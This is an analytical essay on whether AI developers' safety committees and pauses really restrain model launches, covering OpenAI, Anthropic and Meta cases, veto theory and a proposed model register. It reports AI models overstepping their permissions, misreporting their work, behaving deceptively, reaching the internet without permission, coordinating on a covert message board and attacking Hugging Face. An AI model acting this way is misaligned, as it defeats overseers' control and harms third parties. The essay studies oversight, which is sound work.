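Five questions help to separate cheap refusals from costly ones, and real restraint from a company changing its own mind.

1. Who decided, and could anyone have overruled them? If the executives who planned a launch also cancelled it, they may have shown good judgement, but nobody restrained them.
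2. Which criterion, written beforehand, did they apply? Without one, outsiders have little reason to expect the same answer for the next model with the same fault.
3. What did the refusal cost? A gatekeeper that has refused only when it was cheap may not refuse in a close race.
4. What use of the model continued? A model that customers cannot buy may still be writing the company's code.
5. Can an outsider confirm any of this?

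### The committee's two delays

A few days after OpenAI signed its memorandum with California, Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, told the Associated Press that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He would not say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, told the AP that OpenAI's new commitments could be a really big deal or just "words on paper", and that nobody yet knew which.

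On 12 May 2026 Kolter answered the question as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live, reported that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Not For Private Gain quotes more of the transcript, in which Kolter added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, and that this had also delayed the model. He also testified that nobody had pushed back.

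Kolter's sworn testimony is the best public evidence that anyone outside OpenAI's management has slowed a launch. Because he gave it under oath, it is more reliable than a press release. But OpenAI was defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission, and testimony that a nonprofit committee delayed products helps that defence.

Kolter's remark about information also bears on whether a launch can go ahead when the committee says nothing. If a question from the committee can hold up a model until its final review, OpenAI's launches apparently wait for the committee, as they would under an approval right. However, Kolter spoke both times of *requesting* delays, while the memorandum lets the committee *require* safety measures. Unless management refuses a request, outsiders cannot tell whether it has to comply.

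The lack of pushback may mean that management accepted the committee's final say, or that the committee asked only for delays that caused management little trouble. In the second case, nobody has yet tested the committee's power on a launch that mattered. Kolter did not say how long the delays lasted, so a two-day delay would look the same in his account as a two-month one.

One of the two may already have been public. In July 2025, Altman postponed an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) a week before its planned launch, saying OpenAI needed more time for safety tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, as saying "this one can't be deprecated". OpenAI released it on 5 August. The committee may have asked for the delay, or Altman may have decided on it himself.

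Kolter's testimony also weakens the reason he gave for his silence in 2025. He told the court how many delays the committee had requested but named no model or date, so the committee can evidently disclose the number without exposing OpenAI's product plans.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer withholding a finished model from the public. The company gave unusually specific reasons, saying that the model overstepped its permissions and misreported its work.

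Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and stopping it from giving up too early, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program, and the repair needs a server file that the agent has no permission to open. An agent that gives up too early stops at the first error message, while one trained to persist may look for someone else's password. The agent should report the obstacle and ask, but training that rewards finished tasks does little to encourage that. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often than earlier models, but it had not improved enough at staying within its permissions.

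*OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a New York Times account of the decision. Rai relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the model showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor did, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model also tried to use outside tools when doing so could create safety risks.

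No published criterion explains the decision. Jain spoke of an "extremely high bar" for safety and alignment, but the April 2025 framework has no threshold for this kind of conduct. If the Journal is right, OpenAI measured deception in both GPT-6.1 Astra and its predecessor. It may have applied a rule that a new model must not be more deceptive than the old one. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI followed such a rule if it published the rule and both scores.

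It is also unclear who decided. Jain explained the decision but did not claim to have made it, and OpenAI did not credit the committee. If the committee ordered the refusal, this would be its most important known use of the power. If Altman or another executive decided, the case shows that OpenAI's management was willing to give up a launch that autumn, but not that anyone could have forced it to.

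The refusal was costly for OpenAI, which had planned an October launch in both ChatGPT and Codex. It announced the refusal shortly before its annual developer conference, where it usually presents something new. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived nearly two months later. For the illustrative developer with $60 billion a year in revenue, losing 5% of revenue over eight weeks would cost about $460 million. OpenAI probably lost a smaller share, since GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks and customers could keep using it.

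OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol at nearly the same time, so developers still got a new model. Jain's statement covered only Astra and did not include Sol's results on the same two measures.

OpenAI reportedly continued to use Astra's base model, the network before the later training that shapes its conduct. That makes sense if the later training caused the fault, because a developer can repeat that phase from the same base. Reusing the base would also help explain how a successor could follow so soon. If this interpretation is right, OpenAI rejected a version of Astra and kept most of the work, but the company has not confirmed it. Whether staff also continued to use the rejected version matters more for safety, because a model that misreports its actions is a particular problem for people who rely on it to run experiments.

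Anyone can confirm that GPT-6.1 Astra did not launch in October. Outsiders who want to know why have to rely on Jain's statement and on what unnamed people told reporters. The four outside assessors signed their agreements with OpenAI seven weeks later.

The day after the announcement, Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected comments from British academics. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, called it "great news" that companies would stop a release when safety tests fell short. But he wanted independent oversight of such decisions and a way to find out how companies made them. He pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly defined what counts as staying within a model's permissions. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove the problem. GPT-6.2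 Astra could therefore have passed the tests its predecessor failed without being more honest elsewhere.

Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people debated the decision at all, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is partly fair, but carmakers must meet public braking standards that they did not write. Baronchelli also noted that the information released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm, and that tests of one agent may not predict how a group of agents will behave.

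Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was less impressed. He called the decision one small step and said that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see. He wanted governments to set enforceable limits instead.

### Other pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI answered the question about criteria better in August, when it slowed work on GPT-6 Astra. Its framework required the slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), so a rule written beforehand applied, though it was incomplete. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

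It is impossible to say how much this delayed the launch, because OpenAI had announced no release date. A company that never publishes a schedule can call almost any launch delayed. OpenAI began releasing the model 27 days later.

OpenAI's training pauses are weaker evidence about deployment. The company paused training for two weeks in August. In late September, after that month's escape, it stopped training and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which left the judgement to OpenAI. Its existing products kept earning money during both pauses.

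Anthropic also paused some training over the summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the pause lasted several weeks and followed two incidents the company had disclosed in late July. In one of them, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions. Anthropic revealed the pause only around the start of September, so outsiders could not have observed it while it was under way.

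The company's delay that November attracted more attention and caused some confusion. The Business Times reported that Anthropic had delayed the release of a new model and put off pretraining one by at least six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also reported both a pause in general release and a later start to pretraining. Delaying a release is very different from delaying pretraining, because a model that does not exist yet cannot be deployed. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes only the pretraining delay, from November to January.

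Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had instead raised the standards it must meet before training the next generation of models, then found that it did not yet meet them. Tightening standards is more encouraging than loosening them before a launch, but people outside the company could not have used the new standards to predict the delay.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race and said the delay could grow. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety work. The transfers are more convincing evidence than the dates, because the company gives up the other work those employees would have done, and many employees would notice if the transfers hadn't happened. Anthropic continued to sell its existing models during the delay.

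According to Scripps News, Amodei also wrote that holding models back from internal and commercial use had caused "costly delays". It would be useful to know which models he meant and how long Anthropic's own researchers went without them.

A smaller measure in the same announcement may be easier to check. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models. The rule covers internal deployment and sets a fixed period, so an embedded evaluator with access to the company's records could check compliance by comparing two dates. Amodei asked Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every developer. The wait Anthropic accepted alone is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

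In April 2026 Anthropic announced a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not offer it to the public. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave access to several dozen organisations that make or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Amodei later described the model as perhaps the most emblematic evidence of AI's capabilities and risks.

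This restriction probably cost Anthropic more than a short delay would have, because it kept the company's best model from most of its customers. But Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction, so the company could have chosen otherwise. The selected organisations and Anthropic's own staff continued to use the model. Outsiders could confirm more than usual because the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model and found a marked advance in its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The test supported Anthropic's reason for restricting the model, but not its account of how it made the decision.

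Meta offers the weakest case. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, and implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that a Muse model had broken into another company's systems during a badly configured test, so the concerns were plausible. But Zuckerberg controls Meta and did not cite a rule, so the main evidence is his word.

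### Reviews that came late or in a hurry

OpenAI and Microsoft used to run a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review major models before they reached users. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had approved it.

Kevin Roose reported the episode in the *New York Times* in June 2024, with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as a source. Microsoft first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had included an early version and that the board had not reviewed the test in advance. Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, that nobody mentioned the test during a six-hour board meeting, and that OpenAI's independent directors learned of it when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway afterward.

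Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, discussed the episode at the Musk trial. She did not think the model itself had posed a huge risk, but said that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She left at the end of 2024, after the company disbanded two of its safety teams, Courthouse News reports. Her point about precedent is a good one, because people who skip a review for a harmless model learn that they can skip it, and they may not know in advance which model is dangerous.

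Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the same board. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Hagey identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Murati's testimony is about what Altman told her, so it does not establish that the model was released without a review.

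OpenAI did review GPT-4o before releasing it, but the launch date left little time for the review. The company released the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later the *Washington Post* reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests into about a week, and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the paper. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied that the company had cut corners.

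That September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a further analysis after the launch had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI would probably have made the same decision with more time, because the system card it published in August gave the model a borderline medium rating for persuasion, and the framework then in force permitted the release of medium-risk models. But the staff could not have known this at launch, because they did not have the full analysis.

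None of these episodes tests the present committee, which OpenAI re-formed in September 2024. They do show that the record is biased, because companies announced most of the refusals themselves within days or weeks, while the public learned about the skipped and hurried reviews from former employees, journalists and witnesses under oath, in one case about eighteen months after the event. Other skipped or hurried reviews may still be unreported.

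### The cases compared

| Case | Who decided | Criterion written beforehand | Cost | Use that continued | What outsiders can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI committee's two delays (by May 2026) | The committee; no pushback from management | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The number, from sworn testimony |
| OpenAI's open-weight model (July 2025) | Unknown; Altman announced it | None cited | About three weeks | Unknown | The later release, with published misuse tests |
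| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Unknown; Jain explained it | None published | Nearly two months without a new Astra | The base model, reportedly; staff use unknown | That no launch took place |
| Slowdown of GPT-6 Astra (August 2026) | OpenAI, no individual named | The Critical threshold, without its safeguards | Unknown, as no launch date was public | Work that met the new controls | That OpenAI informed the White House |
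| OpenAI's training pauses (August and September 2026) | OpenAI, no individual named | No published test for resuming | Two weeks in August; unknown in September | Products on sale | Very little |
| Anthropic's training pause (summer 2026) | Anthropic, no individual named | None cited | Several weeks | Released models | Very little |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Anthropic, no individual named | None that required it | General sales of its best model | Staff and selected organisations | The model's abilities |
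| Anthropic's pretraining delay (November 2026) | Anthropic; Amodei announced it | A standard it had just raised | At least six weeks | Existing models | Staff transfers, through employees |
| Meta's Muse delay (2026) | Unknown; Zuckerberg announced it | None cited | Unknown | Unknown | Very little |
| GPT-4 test in India (2022) | Microsoft, without the joint board | Approval by the joint board | None; the test went ahead | The test itself | Microsoft's later admission |
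| GPT-4o (May 2024) | OpenAI's leadership | A limit of medium risk | None; OpenAI launched on time | Public release | The rating, and employees' accounts |

The first column has the fewest good answers. The committee's two delays are the only cases where outsiders know that someone other than management asked a developer to wait.

### Other reasons to hold a model back

A company that holds back a model may have motives besides safety, and several of these cases fit more than one.

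Product quality is the most plausible alternative to safety as the reason OpenAI refused to deploy GPT-6.1 Astra. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is unsafe, but it is also a poor product, and business customers would complain. OpenAI might therefore have held it back even if it had no interest in safety. The refusal gives little indication of what the company would do with a dangerous model that customers love.

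The same suspicion arose when OpenAI delayed its open-weight model in July 2025. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had released Kimi K2, a strong open model, that same week, and some observers guessed that OpenAI wanted time to improve its own. When OpenAI released the model in August, it published a study in which its researchers had trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cyberattacks. They concluded that even this version did not reach the High level. Outside experts had reviewed the method. OpenAI could also have used the delay to improve the model, but the study shows that it did the safety testing Altman had described.

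Anthropic's choice of who could use Claude Mythos Preview suggests that it restricted the model for the reason it gave, although a shortage of computing power may have made the decision easier. The model was expensive to run, and by May the company was renting a data centre from Elon Musk to cope with its growth. But a developer short of chips can raise its prices or limit how much each customer uses. It has no particular reason to favour organisations that maintain important software, as Anthropic did.

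Anthropic's pretraining delay may also have cost it less than it appears, because the company would have earned revenue if it used the idle chips to serve customers for those six weeks. A shortage of computing power could also explain why OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol without Astra, since a cheaper model usually needs fewer chips. But GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale and a new Astra followed within two months, which weakens that explanation.

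People have suspected AI developers of seeking publicity since at least February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because others might misuse it. Critics accused the company of advertising its model by calling it dangerous. OpenAI released the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Anthropic faces similar doubts. In June 2026 it proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*) that he did not consider this a genuine call to slow down. Amodei has since written that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points", and that it would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The November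 delay gives his claim some support, because the company lost time. But Amodei does not say what evidence would convince him to stop.

OpenAI also had reasons to want to look careful when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A few days earlier it had disclosed that its models had accessed two government websites, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, CBS News reported. But the Wall Street Journal broke the story, which suggests, though it doesn't prove, that OpenAI had not planned a public show of caution.

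A refusal protects the public just as well if the company made it partly to win praise. But a company can win praise only for refusals that people hear about, so the desire for praise gives it no reason to restrict its own researchers. That desire also cannot explain the committee's two delays, which Kolter would not discuss until he was in court. Concerns about product quality still could, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what was wrong with either model.

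## Why an absence of refusals proves little

For every model that developers held back in 2025 and 2026, they released many others with no public sign of an objection. Critics can take this as proof that gatekeepers approve whatever reaches them, while defenders can answer that staff know what a strict gatekeeper would refuse and never submit it. Either explanation would produce a long run of approvals, so the run does little to show which is right.

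### Power that leaves no trace

People who know that someone can block their plans adjust them beforehand, so that person never has to block them. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions in *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937). An observer who looks only for orders and vetoes will therefore miss much of a powerful person's influence.

A product team might expect its safety committee to refuse any model that gives useful help with biological weapons, and so spend three weeks strengthening the safeguards before asking for approval. The committee could then approve the model in an afternoon, and its minutes would not show that its power to refuse had delayed the launch and made the model safer.

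American presidents' vetoes are the best-studied case. In the simplest models of veto bargaining, a Congress that knows exactly what the president will accept never sends him a bill he would veto. Charles Cameron reported in *Veto Bargaining* (2000) that presidents between 1945 and 1992 vetoed only about one in forty of the public bills they received. They vetoed roughly one in five of the most important bills passed while the other party controlled Congress. Much of the veto's effect came from threats, because Congress usually made concessions after a president threatened a veto.

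This only partly helps the defender. Congress takes veto threats seriously because presidents sometimes carry them out, and anyone can look up when they did. Staff who answer to an AI gatekeeper that has never refused anything have to guess where it would draw the line, and some will guess wrong. A new gatekeeper with real power should therefore refuse more often than one whose standards everybody has learned. An outsider should worry more if it refuses nothing in its first two years than if it refuses nothing over a similar period ten years later.

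The critic's half of the theory comes from Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that people also exercise power by keeping questions from coming up. They imagined a professor who resolves to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting but says nothing when the meeting comes, perhaps because he fears looking disloyal or expects no one to support him. Their *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) called the practice of limiting formal decisions to safe questions "nondecision-making".

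A committee's minutes may show no refusals because engineers drop unsafe models that they know it would refuse, which means the committee has power. The minutes would look the same if engineers dropped complaints because their managers would resent them, but then the managers would have the power.

Bachrach and Baratz used the idea of a non-decision to describe how the powerful shut people out. For an AI developer, it is more useful to define a non-decision broadly, as any choice that nobody put to the gatekeeper or that lapsed without a recorded answer, whatever the reason.

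Some political scientists, including Raymond Wolfinger, objected that countless things fail to happen and that a researcher can blame any of them on hidden power. Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) addressed this problem by comparing Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel towns in Indiana that both had filthy air. East Chicago passed a pollution ordinance in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. A single company, U.S. Steel, dominated Gary, and Crenson concluded that its reputation had discouraged local politicians even though it hardly intervened. The towns may have differed in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it shows that researchers can study a non-decision when a similar place made a decision on the same question. Outsiders have only a handful of AI gatekeepers to compare, and those publish very little.

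### Ten approvals in a row

Suppose an outsider thinks a gatekeeper's power is equally likely to be real or nominal. A gatekeeper with real power would refuse 5% of submissions, and one with nominal power would refuse none. The outsider then sees ten approvals in a row.

A nominal gatekeeper was certain to produce that record. A real one would produce it with a probability of 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%. The probability that the power is real therefore falls from 50% to 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 1), which is about 37%. For a refusal rate *r* and *n* approvals in a row, starting from even odds, the formula is

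probability that the power is real = (1 − *r*)ⁿ ÷ (1 + (1 − *r*)ⁿ)

| Share of submissions a real gatekeeper refuses | After 10 approvals | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% | 45% | 38% |
| 5% | 37% | 26% | 7% |
| 10% | 26% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 1% | Below 0.1% |

If a developer's committee refuses 5% of the models it reviews, it must review 45 models before the chance of seeing no refusals falls below 10%. A developer that submitted eight models a year would take more than five years to reach that number, and by then its committee, standards and models would all have changed.

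How much a run of approvals proves depends mostly on how often a real gatekeeper would refuse, which no outsider knows. Someone might start with even odds that a gatekeeper is real or nominal, and think a real one equally likely to refuse 1% or 20% of submissions. After ten approvals, they should think there is a 66% chance that the gatekeeper is nominal, a 30% chance that it is real but rarely refuses, and a 4% chance that it is real and often refuses. The approvals nearly rule out a gatekeeper that often refuses, but they do much less to distinguish a nominal one from a real one that rarely refuses.

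An absence of refusals is even weaker evidence when staff anticipate the gatekeeper's decisions, because a gatekeeper they respect has less to refuse. Suppose 20 of every 100 models a company finishes are unsafe, and the gatekeeper refuses every unsafe model it sees. If staff hold back half of the unsafe models themselves, the gatekeeper sees 90 models and refuses 10, or 11%. If staff fear it more and hold back 18, it sees 82 and refuses 2, or 2.4%. A nominal gatekeeper would see all 100, refuse none and let 20 unsafe models through. No unsafe model gets past the more feared gatekeeper, yet its refusal rate is closer to the nominal gatekeeper's than to the less feared one's. If an outsider starts with a 50% probability that the more feared gatekeeper's power is real, ten approvals in a row would lower it only to 44%.

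The calculation also treats each approval as a separate piece of evidence. Ten small updates to one model share most of their safeguards, so approving them all may tell an outsider little more than approving two or three. The calculation also assumes that a nominal gatekeeper never refuses, so a single refusal would prove that the power is real. This overstates what a refusal shows, because a company could easily let a powerless committee refuse something that matters little to the company. The two delays Kolter described in court would be stronger evidence if outsiders knew how much they had set the company back.

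### Four kinds of non-decision

A list of approvals and refusals leaves out models that were never submitted for approval. Engineers may have scrapped an unsafe model because they knew it would be refused, or they may have started using a model without asking, as Microsoft did when it tested GPT-4 in India.

In other cases a team submits a model and withdraws it before the committee decides, so the minutes record no refusal. The team might do this when the committee asks for another round of tests and approval looks unlikely. The committee has in effect refused the model if it returns three months later with better safeguards, but the team has got round the committee if the model returns as an internal research tool that needs no approval.

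Someone may also decide that a question is outside the gatekeeper's remit. OpenAI's committee has rights over "safety and security" matters, a phrase the company has not publicly explained. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to reveal whether the committee had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. A reasonable person could call that contract a commercial, political or safety matter, and the committee has a say only if it is treated as a safety matter.

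Choices about how to build a model raise the same difficulty. Not For Private Gain also repeated a rumour that Astra uses a technique that makes the model more capable and cheaper to run, but harder to monitor. If the rumour is true, someone at OpenAI accepted that tradeoff long before the launch. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, so it had grounds to be consulted. If it first heard of the technique at the final review, it could still have refused the launch, but that would have meant discarding months of work.

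Staff also settle some warnings among themselves. A large developer could not run without this, but it goes wrong when those settling a warning do not know what their colleagues have seen.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to stop or pause work before their models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, none of which would appear in a count of refusals.

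The earliest warning came in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), when the team that noticed agents exchanging messages also saw them reaching the internet without permission. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reported that the company knew about this. It would be more accurate to say that one team knew, because by OpenAI's account the leaders who dealt with the trouble in July did not.

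According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), on 27 June staff traced a monitoring alert to a test of the models' hacking ability and advised that there was no need to stop it. They already knew that the agents were using an improvised message board.

That advice was easier to give at the time than it seems in hindsight. The test asked models to hack, so anyone would have expected some signs of hacking. The staff on call also may not have known what the other team had seen in May.

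The decision to resume is harder to defend. The day after the server crash of 4 July, investigators found that somebody had gained administrator access to the server. OpenAI closed the gaps it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. Within a day, agents were back on the internet. According to the technical report, the message board's existence was "not apparent" at that time to the leaders responsible for incident response, although responders had identified it on 27 June, eight days before the investigation began.

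OpenAI handled the crash as a security problem, and a security team can reasonably restart a service once it has repaired it. Whether to keep testing models with their safeguards off after they had just taken over a server was a separate decision, and it is unclear who was responsible for it. In August OpenAI promised to "clarify decision rights" for misalignment incidents, including who may pause an activity and who approves its return. This suggests that staff did not already know who had to approve the restart on 7 July.

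Outsiders also do not know what the Safety and Security Committee had heard before the attack. Its record would show no refusal whether it had heard nothing or had heard everything and raised no objection.

The outside investigation did not fill this gap. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. The scope was 26 June to 13 July, but the investigators focused mostly on the days from 7 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the week from 7 July. Earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. The investigators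 used more than a thousand unredacted records of what the agents did and thought to explain why agents joined the attack. Their remit did not include explaining why the staff let the test continue.

California's lawsuit may eventually produce an answer, but the state alleges that OpenAI met its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI told reporters it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer has.

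OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It now expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert from its new monitors is a false alarm. The alert of 27 June was not a false alarm, so this rule would probably have stopped the test. But the decision still rests with the staff on call, and although the rule makes a pause more likely, it does not make the committee more likely to hear of one.

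It also depends on staff who are willing to press an unwelcome warning. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The three wrote in a joint letter that the firings were making colleagues "afraid to speak" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). One of them, Tomek Korbak, whose job had included communicating with METR, said OpenAI told him he was fired over how he did so. OpenAI said all three had repeatedly broken its rules on handling information, and did not link the firings to METR or the incident.

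Outsiders cannot judge who is right, because the three have reputations to defend and OpenAI has not published its specific reasons. But whether the remaining staff raise future warnings depends on what they believe about the firings, even if that belief is wrong. An analyst who thinks a colleague lost his job for being too open with outsiders has a reason to settle the next doubtful alert quietly.

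### Eleven denials in 33,900 applications

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret American court, has faced the same suspicion for decades. Congress created it in 1978 to decide whether the government may spy on particular people inside the United States for intelligence purposes. From 1979 to 2012 the court denied 11 of the government's more than 33,900 surveillance applications, or about 1 in 3,000. After Edward Snowden leaked documents about mass surveillance in June 2013, critics called the court a rubber stamp.

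Reggie Walton, its presiding judge, answered in two letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee that year. He explained that the government normally sends the court a draft about a week before formally applying. The court's lawyers question the draft, the judge may signal doubts, and the government then revises the application or drops it. Few formal applications are therefore likely to fail. Walton pointed out that ordinary judges had turned down only 5 of 13,593 requests for criminal wiretaps between 2008 and 2012, a rate about as low as his own court's.

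In his second letter, he reported that the court's questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted to it between July and September 2013. The changes were to the information the government supplied or to the powers it received.

This shows that the court did more than approve whatever it received. The judges altered a quarter of the applications, and a count of denials would have missed all of that work. Walton measured only three months, just after the leaks, when the judges had strong reason to be strict, but later counts suggest that the quarter was not a fluke. In 2017 the court modified 391 of 1,614 applications, or 24%. It also denied 50 in part and 26 in full. That was more full denials than in its first 34 years combined, partly because the new counts included drafts that the government had abandoned after the court signalled a refusal.

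The figure does not show how much surveillance the court prevented. A substantive change might mean dropping a target or adding a paragraph of explanation, and outsiders could not read the applications to find out which.

The court's record also omits surveillance that never came before a judge. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency intercepted calls and emails for years under a programme that bypassed the court, so the court's statistics for those years don't include it. The programme stayed secret until the *New York Times* exposed it in December 2005. Similarly, if an AI developer ran its strongest models as research, outside the deployment review, the reviewers' record would omit that use.

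The court also depended on the applicant for its facts. Walton told the *Washington Post* in August 2013 that the court had to rely on the government's information and could not investigate breaches itself. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, all of which the court had approved. Careful questioning can improve an application without revealing what the applicant left out. OpenAI's committee faces much the same problem when it relies on a briefing from the company.

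### When refusals become the score

Outsiders can't reliably judge a committee by how often it refuses deployment, because a company that knew they were doing so could arrange some refusals. It could submit a model it never meant to launch, let the committee turn it down, and publish the result. This would take almost no effort, though no public evidence shows that an AI developer has done it.

Politicians do something similar with vetoes. Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty argued in *The Politics of Blame* (2001) that Congress sometimes sends the president a bill it expects him to veto, so that voters will see him as extreme. The veto is real, but neither side expected the bill to become law.

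Refusals would stop being good evidence if companies staged them. In the calculation above, a single refusal proved that the gatekeeper's power was real, because a nominal gatekeeper never refused. If companies with nominal gatekeepers stage refusals for 5% of submissions, the same rate as a real gatekeeper's, a refusal leaves the probability that the power is real at 50%. If they stage refusals for 10%, and the real gatekeeper is the feared one that refuses only 2.4%, a refusal lowers that probability to about 20%. An outsider who rewarded refusals would then mostly be rewarding companies with nominal gatekeepers.

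An honest committee would feel the pressure too. After a year of being called a rubber stamp, it might refuse a minor feature to prove its independence. Users would lose something useful, and management would learn that it can satisfy the committee by giving up minor features.

Even if outsiders counted changes as well as refusals, as Walton did, a developer would still be tempted to manipulate the count. A developer that wanted to give a new model to 500 companies could ask for 1,000 and let the committee halve the number. Registers of withdrawn submissions, and test submissions that a gatekeeper ought to refuse, would be harder to manipulate if outsiders controlled them.

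## What evidence would show the power in use

A count of refusals includes only cases where somebody asked the gatekeeper for a decision. Better evidence would also cover what happened before that request, and would come from records and people that the developer cannot influence afterwards.

### A register of every model

The simplest check is a register in which the developer lists every model at a fixed stage of training, before anyone knows whether it will be good enough to launch. The stage should be unambiguous, such as the day a training run passes a set amount of computing. For each model, the developer records the planned uses, the release criteria for each use and the name of the gatekeeper. The developer must later record an outcome for every planned use: approved, approved with changes, refused, withdrawn, abandoned, or judged to be outside the gatekeeper's remit. If six months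 pass without an outcome, someone must explain why.

In a hypothetical case, a developer registers a model called Heron on 2 March with three planned uses: programming by staff, experiments on the design of its successor, and public release. In May the safety committee approves staff programming, on condition that Heron has no internet access. In June the team asks to release Heron to the public, the committee questions the tests of Heron's safeguards, and the team withdraws the request. Researchers have been using Heron to design its successor since April, and nobody has asked the committee about that use.

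The committee's minutes would contain one approval and no refusals. An auditor who also had the register would find a withdrawn request and, by September, an overdue entry for the experiments. The auditor could see from the company's computing logs that the experiments began in April, and could then ask who had allowed them.

Drug regulation shows how much a list of formal refusals can miss. *New drug submissions in Canada* covers the 272 drugs with new active ingredients that Health Canada considered between December 2015 and the end of 2022. The regulator approved 257 of them and formally refused only two submissions. Companies withdrew another 14, including 11 after Health Canada found gaps in the data that would have ruled out approval.

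A developer could keep a model off the register by stopping just short of the computing threshold or by calling the model a variant of one already listed. An auditor can look for this by comparing the computing used for the listed models with the company's total chip use, which is hard to hide because the company pays for it. If the listed models account for 70% of the computing, the developer has to explain the other 30%. A developer could also describe a planned use as "research", which can cover almost anything.

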